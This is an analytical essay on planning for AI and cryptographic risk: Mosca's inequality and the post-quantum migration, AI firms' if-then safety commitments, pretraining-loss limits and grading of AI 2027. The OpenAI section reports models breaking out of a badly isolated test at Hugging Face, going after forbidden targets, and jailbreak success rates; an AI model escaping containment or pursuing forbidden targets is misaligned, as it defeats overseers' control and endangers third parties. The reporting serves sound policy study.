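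False alarms would probably also be more common. All the official scenarios have the sea rising for centuries, so a wall that London raises too early will eventually be needed. But an AI trend can flatten at any point, and a trigger set at 0.2 per cent of the dangerous level would often start work against a threat that never arrived. That is tolerable for drafting a law or training inspectors. For an expensive measure with a lead time of several years, there may be no trigger level that leaves enough time to act and also provides convincing evidence of the threat. A government would then have to decide whether to begin without waiting for a trigger.

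## The move to post-quantum cryptography and planning backwards from a deadline

A large quantum computer, which would calculate with the quantum states of objects such as atoms, could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. Nobody knows when anyone will build one, but governments and companies have already begun the long and expensive work of replacing the vulnerable encryption. They plan this work backwards from deadlines instead of waiting for a trigger. In December 2026 American officials urged them to go faster, largely because AI models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use.

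### What a quantum computer would break

When a browser opens a bank's website, the browser and the bank's server must agree on a secret key over a connection that others can read. They do this with public-key cryptography, which uses pairs of keys in which one is public and the other is kept private by its owner. The method is safe only as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

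In RSA, one of the two main families, the public half of the key contains the product of two large prime numbers. A computer can multiply the primes in an instant, but no existing machine could recover them from a product 2048 binary digits (bits) long, a common size today. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the other family, a computer can easily take a given number of steps from one point on a curve to another, but it can't easily find the number of steps from the two points alone.

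In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Anyone with such a computer could read messages and forge the digital signatures that prove a software update or payment order is genuine. Ciphers that use a single shared key are in less danger. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, expects quantum computers to weaken them significantly, but longer keys can make up for the loss.

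An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later with a quantum computer, a tactic called "harvest now, decrypt later". The National Security Agency (NSA), America's codebreaking agency, warns in an advisory quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) that adversaries are already doing this. The threat is serious for data that must stay secret for years, such as medical records or the names of informants, but slight for a card payment, because the card will have expired. Nobody can re-encrypt a copy that a foreign intelligence service already holds. A trigger that waits for a quantum computer would therefore work badly, because adversaries could already have copied the data, and a government that built such a machine would probably keep it secret.

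### Mosca's inequality

Mosca condensed the problem into a short test, which Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* sets out. There is exposure whenever

x + y > z

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration takes, and z the number of years until someone can break the old encryption.

Suppose messages must stay secret for 10 years (x), migration takes 8 years (y), and attackers will be able to break the current encryption in 12 years (z). The organisation sends its last vulnerable message in year 8, and that message must stay secret until year 18. Attackers can read it from year 12, which leaves six years of exposure. Messages from the first two years are safe because they no longer need to be secret by year 12, but everything sent between year 2 and year 8 is exposed for part of the time it must stay secret. To avoid this, the organisation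 would have to finish migrating by year 2, so it should have started six years ago.

An organisation can estimate from its own records how long its data must stay secure (x) and how long its migration will take (y). Only the time until a quantum computer can break its current cryptography (z) requires a forecast of technology. In April 2015, Mosca put the chance that a quantum computer would break some fundamental public-key cryptography at 1 in 7 by 2026 and 1 in 2 by 2031. No such break is publicly known. If his odds were right and no break has happened in secret, the chance of one by 2031 is now 5 in 12, or about 42 per cent.

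A planner who distrusts these odds can still use the test to calculate how late a break must come for the data to be safe. If an agency's data must stay secret for ten years, the break must come after 2040 if the agency finishes the move in 2030, or after 2045 if it finishes in 2035. The agency then has to decide only whether a break between 2040 and 2045 is likely enough to justify the cost of finishing five years earlier.

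### Falling estimates of the hardware

When a quantum computer could break RSA encryption depends on how large the machine must be and how fast engineers can build larger ones. Size is measured in physical qubits, the machine's basic units, which make frequent errors. Fowler and colleagues, then Gidney and Ekerå, and later Gidney alone estimated how many physical qubits it would take to break 2048-bit RSA.

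| Year of estimate | Physical qubits needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 billion | About a day |
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |

The requirement fell a thousandfold in 13 years, halving about every 16 months on average. Nearly all of this came from better algorithms and error correction, so it is algorithmic progress in the same sense as in AI. A planner who counted only the qubits in existing machines would have missed it.

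The latest step makes the machine smaller partly by running it longer, and it may have to run twenty times as long. This does little to help defenders, because building the machine is the hard part, and an attacker with ten years of stored messages can wait a week for a result. Today's hardware is still very far from what the attack requires. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA, lists 21 as the largest number that a quantum computer has factored with Shor's method.

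### Standards and deadlines

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, asked the world's cryptographers for replacements in 2016. It accepted 69 candidates the following year and invited everyone to attack them. Some failed late in the process. SIKE had reached the fourth round when two researchers in Belgium broke it in 2022, in about an hour on a single processor core.

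NIST finalised three standards in August 2024, one for agreeing on keys and two for signatures. They run on ordinary computers and rest on mathematical problems for which nobody knows a fast quantum solution. According to SecureW2, a company that sells certificate software, the remaining problem is more operational than cryptographic, because an organisation has to reissue every digital certificate it uses.

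| Plan | What must move | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US memorandum, 2022 | Federal systems | 2035 |
| UK guidance, 2025 | Inventory and plan | 2028 |
| | Highest priorities | 2031 |
| | Everything | 2035 |
| US order, June 2026 | Key agreement in the most important federal systems | End of 2030 |
| | Signatures in those systems | End of 2031 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, December 2026 | The companies' own systems | First half of 2027 |

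The June order brought the American target forward by four to five years (The Hacker News, 2026). The order's later date for signatures makes sense under Mosca's inequality. A forger needs a working quantum computer while people still trust the signature, so stored signatures are at much less risk than stored secrets. For most signatures x, the time the data must stay secure, is close to zero, and the test is whether y, the time migration takes, exceeds z, the time until a quantum computer can break the encryption.

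Systems that hold classified information follow a separate, earlier timetable, with a deadline of 1 January 2027 (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (Ivezic 2026) covers 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep setting earlier dates. Britain has so far kept its existing dates, and in December its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called for urgent action to meet them.

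Adoption has been quick where a few companies could make the change for everyone. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that post-quantum key agreement protected more than half of the human-generated traffic on its network, up from just over a third that March. Browser makers had switched it on through automatic updates, so most users didn't need to do anything. The figure covers only one company's network and is weak evidence about adoption in other systems, such as hospital databases or factory controls.

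*MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) relays a finding by MITRE, an American research organisation, that vendors are shipping the new key agreement while signatures lag. One reason is that a signature under the main new standard takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, and some devices and protocols have no room for it. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, expected finding and replacing old cryptography to take teams of engineers many years.

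### Two surprises from AI

In September 2026 people working with AI agents used ordinary hardware to factor larger RSA numbers than anyone had before. The public record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that on 3 September Eric Lu announced he had factored an 862-bit number. On 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026).

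*Is RSA broken?* attributes the records to faster engineering, not new mathematics. It estimates that a 2048-bit number is still about 35 billion times as hard to factor as the 896-bit one. If an attacker's compute grew fivefold a year, as training compute has, closing that gap would take about 15 years. By the same formula, a 1024-bit number is only about 30 times as hard to factor as the 896-bit one. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that Weis considers 1024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations that own large numbers of AI chips.

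NIST stopped approving 1024-bit keys for new signatures at the end of 2013, so the factoring records threaten old equipment that nobody has updated. They do not break the RSA keys that current standards require.

The second surprise, which may have wider effects, became public on 2 December. The NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. The companies said the new post-quantum standards do not have these weaknesses.

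None of these statements names an algorithm. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the outside evidence, which points towards elliptic curves but is thin. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack by ordinary computers on widely used 256-bit curves, and the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was "broken". Cryptographers can use that word for any attack that is faster than it should be, even if it is impractical to carry out. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the warnings. It is no longer safe to assume that only short, old keys are at risk, though it would be wrong to conclude that AI has cracked the internet's encryption.

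For a planner, z is now the time until the first break of any kind. Suppose the chance of a quantum break by 2035 is 20 per cent and the chance of a mathematical one is 10 per cent. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 28 per cent. A mathematical break could also come with less warning, because nobody has to build a large machine first.

The migration helps against both because it replaces the vulnerable algorithms regardless of what breaks them. That was partly luck, because if the models had found a serious flaw in lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the three new standards, governments would have been rushing everyone towards the weaker system. Anthropic published research on lattices on 30 November, but outside cryptographers judged that it didn't threaten cryptography in use, and NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards.

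The official secrecy makes the migration harder to plan. A hospital that does not know which algorithm is weak will struggle to decide which systems to change first. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration will be far more expensive and disruptive than a planned one and could take important systems down. The agencies can reply that details would help attackers before defenders had moved, which is a fair reason to delay disclosure but a poor one to withhold the details indefinitely.

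### Cryptographic agility

Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace an algorithm quickly without rebuilding the systems that use it. One way to achieve this, described in Infosecurity Magazine, is to put a layer of software between an organisation's applications and its cryptographic libraries. An application calls the layer to encrypt a message, and the layer selects the algorithm. If a bank had an algorithm written into each of 400 applications, it would have to change all of them to replace it. With the layer, it would change only the layer, though it would still have to test the applications.

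In Mosca's terms, agility shortens y, the time the next migration takes. If data must stay secret for ten years (x) and the break is twelve years away (z), cutting y from eight years to one brings x + y to 11 and removes the exposure. Agility does not protect messages that an attacker has already stored. If the break came in five years, the organisation would still face six years of exposure, because the data must stay secret for longer than five years.

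Agility requires an inventory, because organizations cannot replace algorithms they do not know they use. The June order told two American agencies to write guidance on a "cryptographic bill of materials", a list of the cryptography inside each product, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Agility also requires backup algorithms, and in 2025 NIST chose one for key agreement, HQC, that does not rely on lattices. In the meantime, many browsers combine an old algorithm with a new one, so an attacker has to defeat both.

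Replacing old algorithms has been slow so far. Researchers found a serious weakness in SHA-1, a widely used method of fingerprinting data, in 2005, and NIST plans to finish retiring it in 2030. Satellites, cars and payment terminals may have algorithms built into their chips, which software cannot change. A system that accepts several algorithms is only as safe as the weakest one it still allows, so organisations have to remove the old ones as well as add the new. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA told operators of classified systems to do this in its December guidance.

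### Why cryptographers could agree on a plan

Experts disagree about when a quantum computer able to break the old encryption will arrive, but they agree that the encryption has failed once someone can work out a private key from a public one in a reasonable time. Anyone can check a claimed factorization of an RSA number by multiplying the two primes, as with the pair Weis published. Experts have no comparable test for when an AI system becomes dangerous.

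Organisations preparing for quantum computers also have a replacement for the cryptography at risk. If no quantum computer able to break current cryptography ever appears, those that migrated will have spent money early and accepted larger signatures, but their systems will work much as before. The deep uncertainty is therefore only about the date, which affects how fast to move but not what to do. People worried about an AI system that resists control cannot swap it for one that does the same work and is known to be safe.

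Incentives also favour migration to post-quantum cryptography. A bank that migrates protects its own customers and loses no ground to its rivals, and China has as much reason as the United States to protect its secrets from future quantum computers. By contrast, a company that holds back an AI model puts itself at a disadvantage to competitors that don't. The main obstacle to migration is that the benefits are invisible and distant, and deadlines address that fairly well by forcing organisations to budget for the work.

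Even with these advantages, progress was slow. Shor published his result in 1994, NIST opened its competition 22 years later, and the first American deadline for ordinary federal systems falls 36 years after the discovery. The delay was tolerable because quantum hardware developed slowly. If it had improved as quickly as AI did in 2026, a quantum computer able to break existing public-key encryption would probably have arrived before the new standards.

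## AI companies' if-then commitments as thresholds come near

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have relied on if-then commitments rather than deadlines. These are promises to take a stated safety measure if an AI system reaches a stated capability. Governments could set deadlines for post-quantum cryptography because they had a replacement ready, but AI developers have no safe substitute for a dangerous model, and nobody knows in which year such a model will appear. By 2026 the companies' models had reached or come close to some of the more serious thresholds, where keeping the promise is far more burdensome.

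### Choosing the safeguard before the capability exists

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, explains if-then commitments, an idea he had helped develop the year before. His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. A company or regulator picks a capability as a tripwire, such as advising a would-be attacker well enough that they have a substantial chance of building and releasing a catastrophic weapon. If a model has this capability, the developer may offer only a version that determined users reliably fail to get such advice from, and must store the model weights where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them. A developer that cannot do both should not release or even keep the model until it can.

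People who disagree about when a model will cross a threshold can accept the same if-then commitment. Those who expect it next year also expect the safeguards next year, while those who think it is decades away expect the company to pay for little more than regular tests until then.

A company still needs a forecast to decide how many security engineers to hire, but the promise to pause protects it if that forecast is wrong. A developer whose safeguards are late can stop training, whereas flood planners who start a wall too late cannot hold back the sea. Suppose the safeguards take 18 months to build and the capability arrives after 10. The company must then either pause for eight months or have a dangerous model without proper safeguards for that time. Pausing also hurts the company more than any other part of the promise, because rivals keep working.

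Someone also has to find out whether a model has the capability. Ideally, researchers would give the model to untrained people and see whether they could produce a weapon, but this can't be done safely. Researchers can substitute a harmless laboratory task, but that is slow and expensive, so most tests consist of questions about biology or chemistry. Answering these is easier than advising a weapon-maker, so a model that does badly is unlikely to be dangerous, but one that does well may or may not be. The tests are therefore informative while models are weak, but stop being so at about the time models might become dangerous. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by bringing the safeguards into force when tests show that the capability is near.

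### The parts of a commitment

A complete commitment needs a threshold, a test, a safeguard, a decision-maker and some way for outsiders to check. The table shows OpenAI's version of each part for the highest level of hacking ability, which it calls Critical. The details come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and its statements of August and September 2026.

| Part | OpenAI's version for Critical cyber capability |
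|---|---|
| Threshold | Without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal |
| Test | Public and private benchmarks, plus assessments by experts |
| Safeguard | Enough protection to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, during development as well as after release |
| Decision-maker | OpenAI, advised by an internal group of its own leaders |
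| Verification | OpenAI announces its conclusions and works with government agencies and safety organisations of its choice |

The threshold is fairly specific, but OpenAI defines the safeguard only by its intended result, and the company itself judges whether it has achieved that result.

In 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had a threshold for help with biological or chemical weapons, but their commitments differed in how specific they were. OpenAI attached fixed consequences to each level of risk. Anthropic listed the safeguards in some detail but described the trigger loosely, as a substantial increase in the risk of deliberate catastrophe. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards, but would decide case by case which safeguards to apply to which capability. One company could therefore have been obliged to withhold a model while another with the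 same model was free to choose its response.

Some variety is useful in a young field because nobody yet knows which approach works. But it makes a joint response harder, because a company can truthfully say that its model has not crossed its own threshold even when a rival's similar model has crossed the rival's. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues still found substantial differences between published thresholds and no reliable way to confirm whether a model had crossed one.

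### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the containment levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models they would apply to. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The May version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

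That same month, 20 months after the first version of its policy, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. They include classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company says the policy made it build them and that the cost was reasonable.

Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, dated 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explains that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Stronger models had also appeared by the time such studies finished. If a trial takes eight months and the relevant ability doubles every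 four months, the newest model at the end is four times as capable as the one tested.

Anthropic's other reasons concern what one company can do alone. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the US government was prioritizing economic growth and competition. Some safeguards for later levels may also be impossible without government help. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the security needed to protect model weights from the most capable states as "currently not possible".

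The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding but promises to grade openly. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

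In November the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026), reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed it, as did people who want AI to develop faster. The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cite the abandoned pause as evidence.

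The critics have a good point about timing. A promise to pause matters only when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic says it changed the policy before reaching the levels where it would have been. In its defence, a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Anthropic also says it rejected the option of keeping the promise in name by defining the higher levels so loosely that any safeguards would comply. But by its own account, it recognised from the start that a single company probably couldn't put the later safeguards in place alone, and it hoped governments would be ready to help by then. The commitment therefore depended on a forecast about politics, which was wrong.

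### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's framework dates from December 2023. As Karnofsky describes the early version, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated High after safeguards were added, and could not continue developing one that still rated Critical. In the later version, OpenAI can continue developing a Critical model if it judges that the safeguards make the risk small enough.

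Scores on one type of hacking competition rose from 27 per cent for OpenAI's best model in August 2025 to 76 per cent for another in November. OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach its "High" level of cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). This is sensible when tests are unclear, because the company can protect a model without first proving that it is dangerous.

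The next level came before OpenAI was ready for it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and arranged for outside tests.

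Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. The largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring took about 20 per cent as much compute as the work it covered. Staff were supposed to stop the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

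OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. The company planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities at first.

OpenAI evidently did more than change a label, but the framework may not be the main reason. The two-week pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI names both the break-in and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down. Astra had no part in the break-in and was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the models that broke in were all below the level at which the framework required safeguards during development. They broke in during a badly isolated test. A capability threshold gives little protection when a somewhat weaker model can already escape. OpenAI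 itself concluded that it needed to go beyond the framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not the model had crossed a threshold.

Outsiders also cannot easily judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have about a 59 per cent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further safeguards, including classifiers and closer monitoring of risky accounts. In another test, modelled on the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol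 without its normal safeguards went after forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but the tests do not establish how much risk is acceptable, and OpenAI decides that itself.

The people who assess catastrophic risks at OpenAI changed in the summer of 2026. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which did this work, at the end of July. OpenAI denies this, but TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) lists changes that are not in dispute. Senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular risks, such as biology and hacking, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The preparedness team's former head now works on self-improving AI. The previous head of safety, the head of ethics and the chief futurist have left, as Axios'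 *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also reports.

Spreading the work out may put risk analysts closer to the engineers, but it may also leave nobody who sees all of the work or has enough independence to stop a release. OpenAI has not said who made the decision in August, so the slowdown is weak evidence for either possibility.

In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both models had compromised its most difficult simulated company network, without help, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised it. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result supports OpenAI's Critical rating, as the institute says, but it can't show whether the models' safeguards work, because the institute had switched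 them off. It also came three months after OpenAI had decided about release.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

A company can also delay a model's general release without stopping its research. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first.

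Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Defenders mainly need to find and repair flaws, while attackers need to exploit them. Keeping the model from attackers was therefore more clearly useful than giving it to defenders, though a working exploit helps defenders see which repairs are urgent.

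The defenders' head start lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released for general use Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Those safeguards prolong the defenders' advantage as long as they work and no rival offers the same ability without similar safeguards.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window" and argues for getting advanced AI to defenders quickly. It also lists old problems, such as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance, that take longer to fix than a model takes to find a flaw. Suppose a supplier repairs a flaw within a week and each hospital installs updates every six months, with the hospitals' update dates spread evenly over the year. By the end of a two-month head start for defenders, fewer than a third of the hospitals would have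 the repair.

### What the promises changed

The best evidence that commitments changed behaviour is at the middle levels. Anthropic says it developed its classifiers to comply with its own ASL-3 standard. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some companies have since introduced similar classifiers. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such frameworks. Much of this account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in it, and the companies might have built some of the safeguards anyway to protect their reputations. But the timing is consistent with the commitments having had an effect, and a company that needed safeguards in order to launch had an obvious reason to hire people to build them.

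Anthropic and OpenAI both applied safeguards when they could not rule out a dangerous capability, so unclear measurements made them more careful with their own models. But a company that can say only that its model may be dangerous has a weak argument for asking its rivals to stop. Anthropic makes this point about biology, and the same problem applies to its threshold for automated research, which METR could say only was plausibly crossed.

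Competition did the most damage to the most burdensome commitments. Mengesha and colleagues argue that, without verification and enforcement, pressure to keep pace with rivals tends to defeat voluntary restraint. Anthropic's retreat fits that argument well. OpenAI's pause is a partial exception, since the company reports great cost and research delays, but much of the work stopped for only two weeks, and the pause followed an embarrassing public incident. Neither company has shown that it would stop for a year while others continued.

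Mengesha and colleagues want governments to be able to harmonise, verify and enforce the commitments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a voluntary step in that direction, a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk staff. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and track figures such as the share of AI research that AI performs. This could make a threshold easier to verify, but companies would still lose as much by respecting it.

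### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that would apply to every company and depend less on judgement. Developers would agree on levels of pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a level until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Later that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

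Unlike the older idea of limiting compute, a limit on loss also restricts algorithmic progress in pretraining, because better methods lower the loss. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers loss to compute for this reason, but isn't sure it is exactly the right measure.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists several problems that Pachocki concedes. Scores are hard to compare across companies, a given loss does not correspond to any particular danger, the measure ignores progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go. Mowshowitz thinks comparison across companies can wait, because the path of each company's own models matters most at first.

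Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in reply and offered to work on shared measures. He shares the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, but objects that companies could easily game a limit on loss. He also objects that, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the limit would push companies to do more of it. Reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. For example, a model can learn to earn rewards without doing what its developers intended. Lorica highlights another of Anthropic's objections, that companies could use a halt to find better training methods. If methods improved sixfold during a one-year halt, the first training run afterwards would get six times as much from the same chips, so progress would come in a jump instead of steadily.

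Larsen and colleagues illustrate how easy gaming might be by imagining a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If one token in 200 of the test text contained a Z, and the model gave each of those a probability of one in 500 million, its average loss would rise by about 0.1. That equals nearly eight months of OpenAI's recent progress, yet the model would be almost as useful as before. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but subtler ones, such as leaving out training data that resembles the test, would be harder to catch.

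Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the best estimate of what a limit could achieve. He compared open-weight models and found that capability scores at a fixed loss still rose about 52 per cent as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading private models behaved the same way, a strict limit would cut their progress on Epoch AI's index from 14 points a year to about 7, roughly the pace before reasoning models. Ivanov is unsure that the result would carry over, and the limit would probably slow progress less if companies moved effort into the stages it did not cover. Halving the pace would still give slower institutions twice as long to prepare. Larsen and colleagues judge the proposal good but weaker than other ways of slowing development, and would use it alongside them.

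The proposal also shifts the burden of proof. The older commitments let a company continue until someone shows that a model is dangerous, unless the company chooses to be cautious. A loss limit would require the company to stop at an agreed number and wait until someone showed that it could understand and monitor the next model. Tests of understanding may prove as ambiguous as Anthropic's tests of biology, but that ambiguity would prolong the wait. Every company with a model close to the limit would therefore have a strong motive to argue for an easy milestone.

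## AI 2040 and planning by writing out one future in detail

Writing out one future in detail can expose problems with a limit on AI development that looks sensible, because the writer has to work out what a rival company or country would do the week after it took effect. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses this method, describing events year by year and sometimes month by month. It published a forecast in this form in April 2025 and a recommended plan in July 2026.

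### How AI 2027 has fared

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, until superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. The published version has two endings, one in which the AI race continues and one in which it slows down. They aimed for accuracy, but 2027 was only the single year they thought most likely for human-level AI, and their median dates were later.

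Because the predictions were concrete, the group could grade them itself. The table shows some results from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
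| Leader's advantage over American rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

SWE-bench scores rose by only 2.5 points, instead of the predicted 13. The revenue forecast was much closer than the AI Digest survey's.

To combine such results, the AI Futures Project compares each quantity's actual rate of change with its rate in the scenario. It estimated that overall progress in 2025 was 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. In the scenario, AI takes over all programming around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, it would take 32 months, until late 2027. The group then moved the date to mid-2028 because it expects compute and research staff to grow more slowly. The 65 per cent estimate is uncertain. A plain average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75 per cent, but seven of them concern compute.

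By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. It also listed some clear errors. China had not merged its AI projects, which the scenario had expected by mid-2026, and the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario's OpenBrain. The largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey the group had chosen to measure it. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded that July, Kokotajlo said that the break-in at Hugging Face was a worse case of misalignment than anything the scenario had described for 2026.

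The group's dates have moved in both directions. They grew later over 2025, and then AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. One of the methods behind the August dates is simple enough to check. Suppose AI now makes programmers u times as fast, an Automated Coder would make them U times as fast, and the extra speed, u − 1, doubles every d months. The time remaining is

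t = d · log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's central guesses were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which give 21 months, or spring 2028. If u were only 1.04, roughly the lowest value he considers possible, the result would be 44 months, or spring 2030. Methods based on revenue and on METR's time horizons gave dates similar to his central one, which he finds encouraging. This agreement is fairly weak support, because the same few people chose the inputs to all three methods, largely by judgement.

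The group's record so far is respectable, but it mostly covers the part of the story that was easier to predict, in which existing trends continue. We can't yet tell whether the group foresaw what happens once AI does most AI research and governments react.

### Putting a policy into a story

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone who recommends an AI policy should be able to write a plausible, detailed sequence of events in which it makes the world better. Scenario scrutiny requires only one future in which the policy works, whereas GO-Science's stress tests examine how a policy fares in several. After each event, the writer asks what happens next and whether any government or company could do better for itself by acting differently.

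The group's plan failed this test at first. It called for the United States and China to agree to pause before either had an AI better than the best human programmers. But if one country paused while the other kept training in secret, the first would fall behind, and each government would know that the other was tempted to cheat. A robust agreement would need a way to check what both sides' chips were doing, and much of that technology did not exist. The group added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American crash programme for COVID-19 vaccines. This also changed what the group recommended for the present, because the equipment has to be ready before negotiators need it.

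Kokotajlo has since said that a deal could start without new technology. Inspectors could visit the data centres and check by hand that the chips were cold and switched off. The owners would lose the income from those machines until new, monitored data centres were ready, which he thinks would take 6 to 18 months. The repair therefore makes a pause much cheaper but is not strictly necessary. The first draft had overlooked this expensive option, and a policy can fail scrutiny simply because of such an omission.

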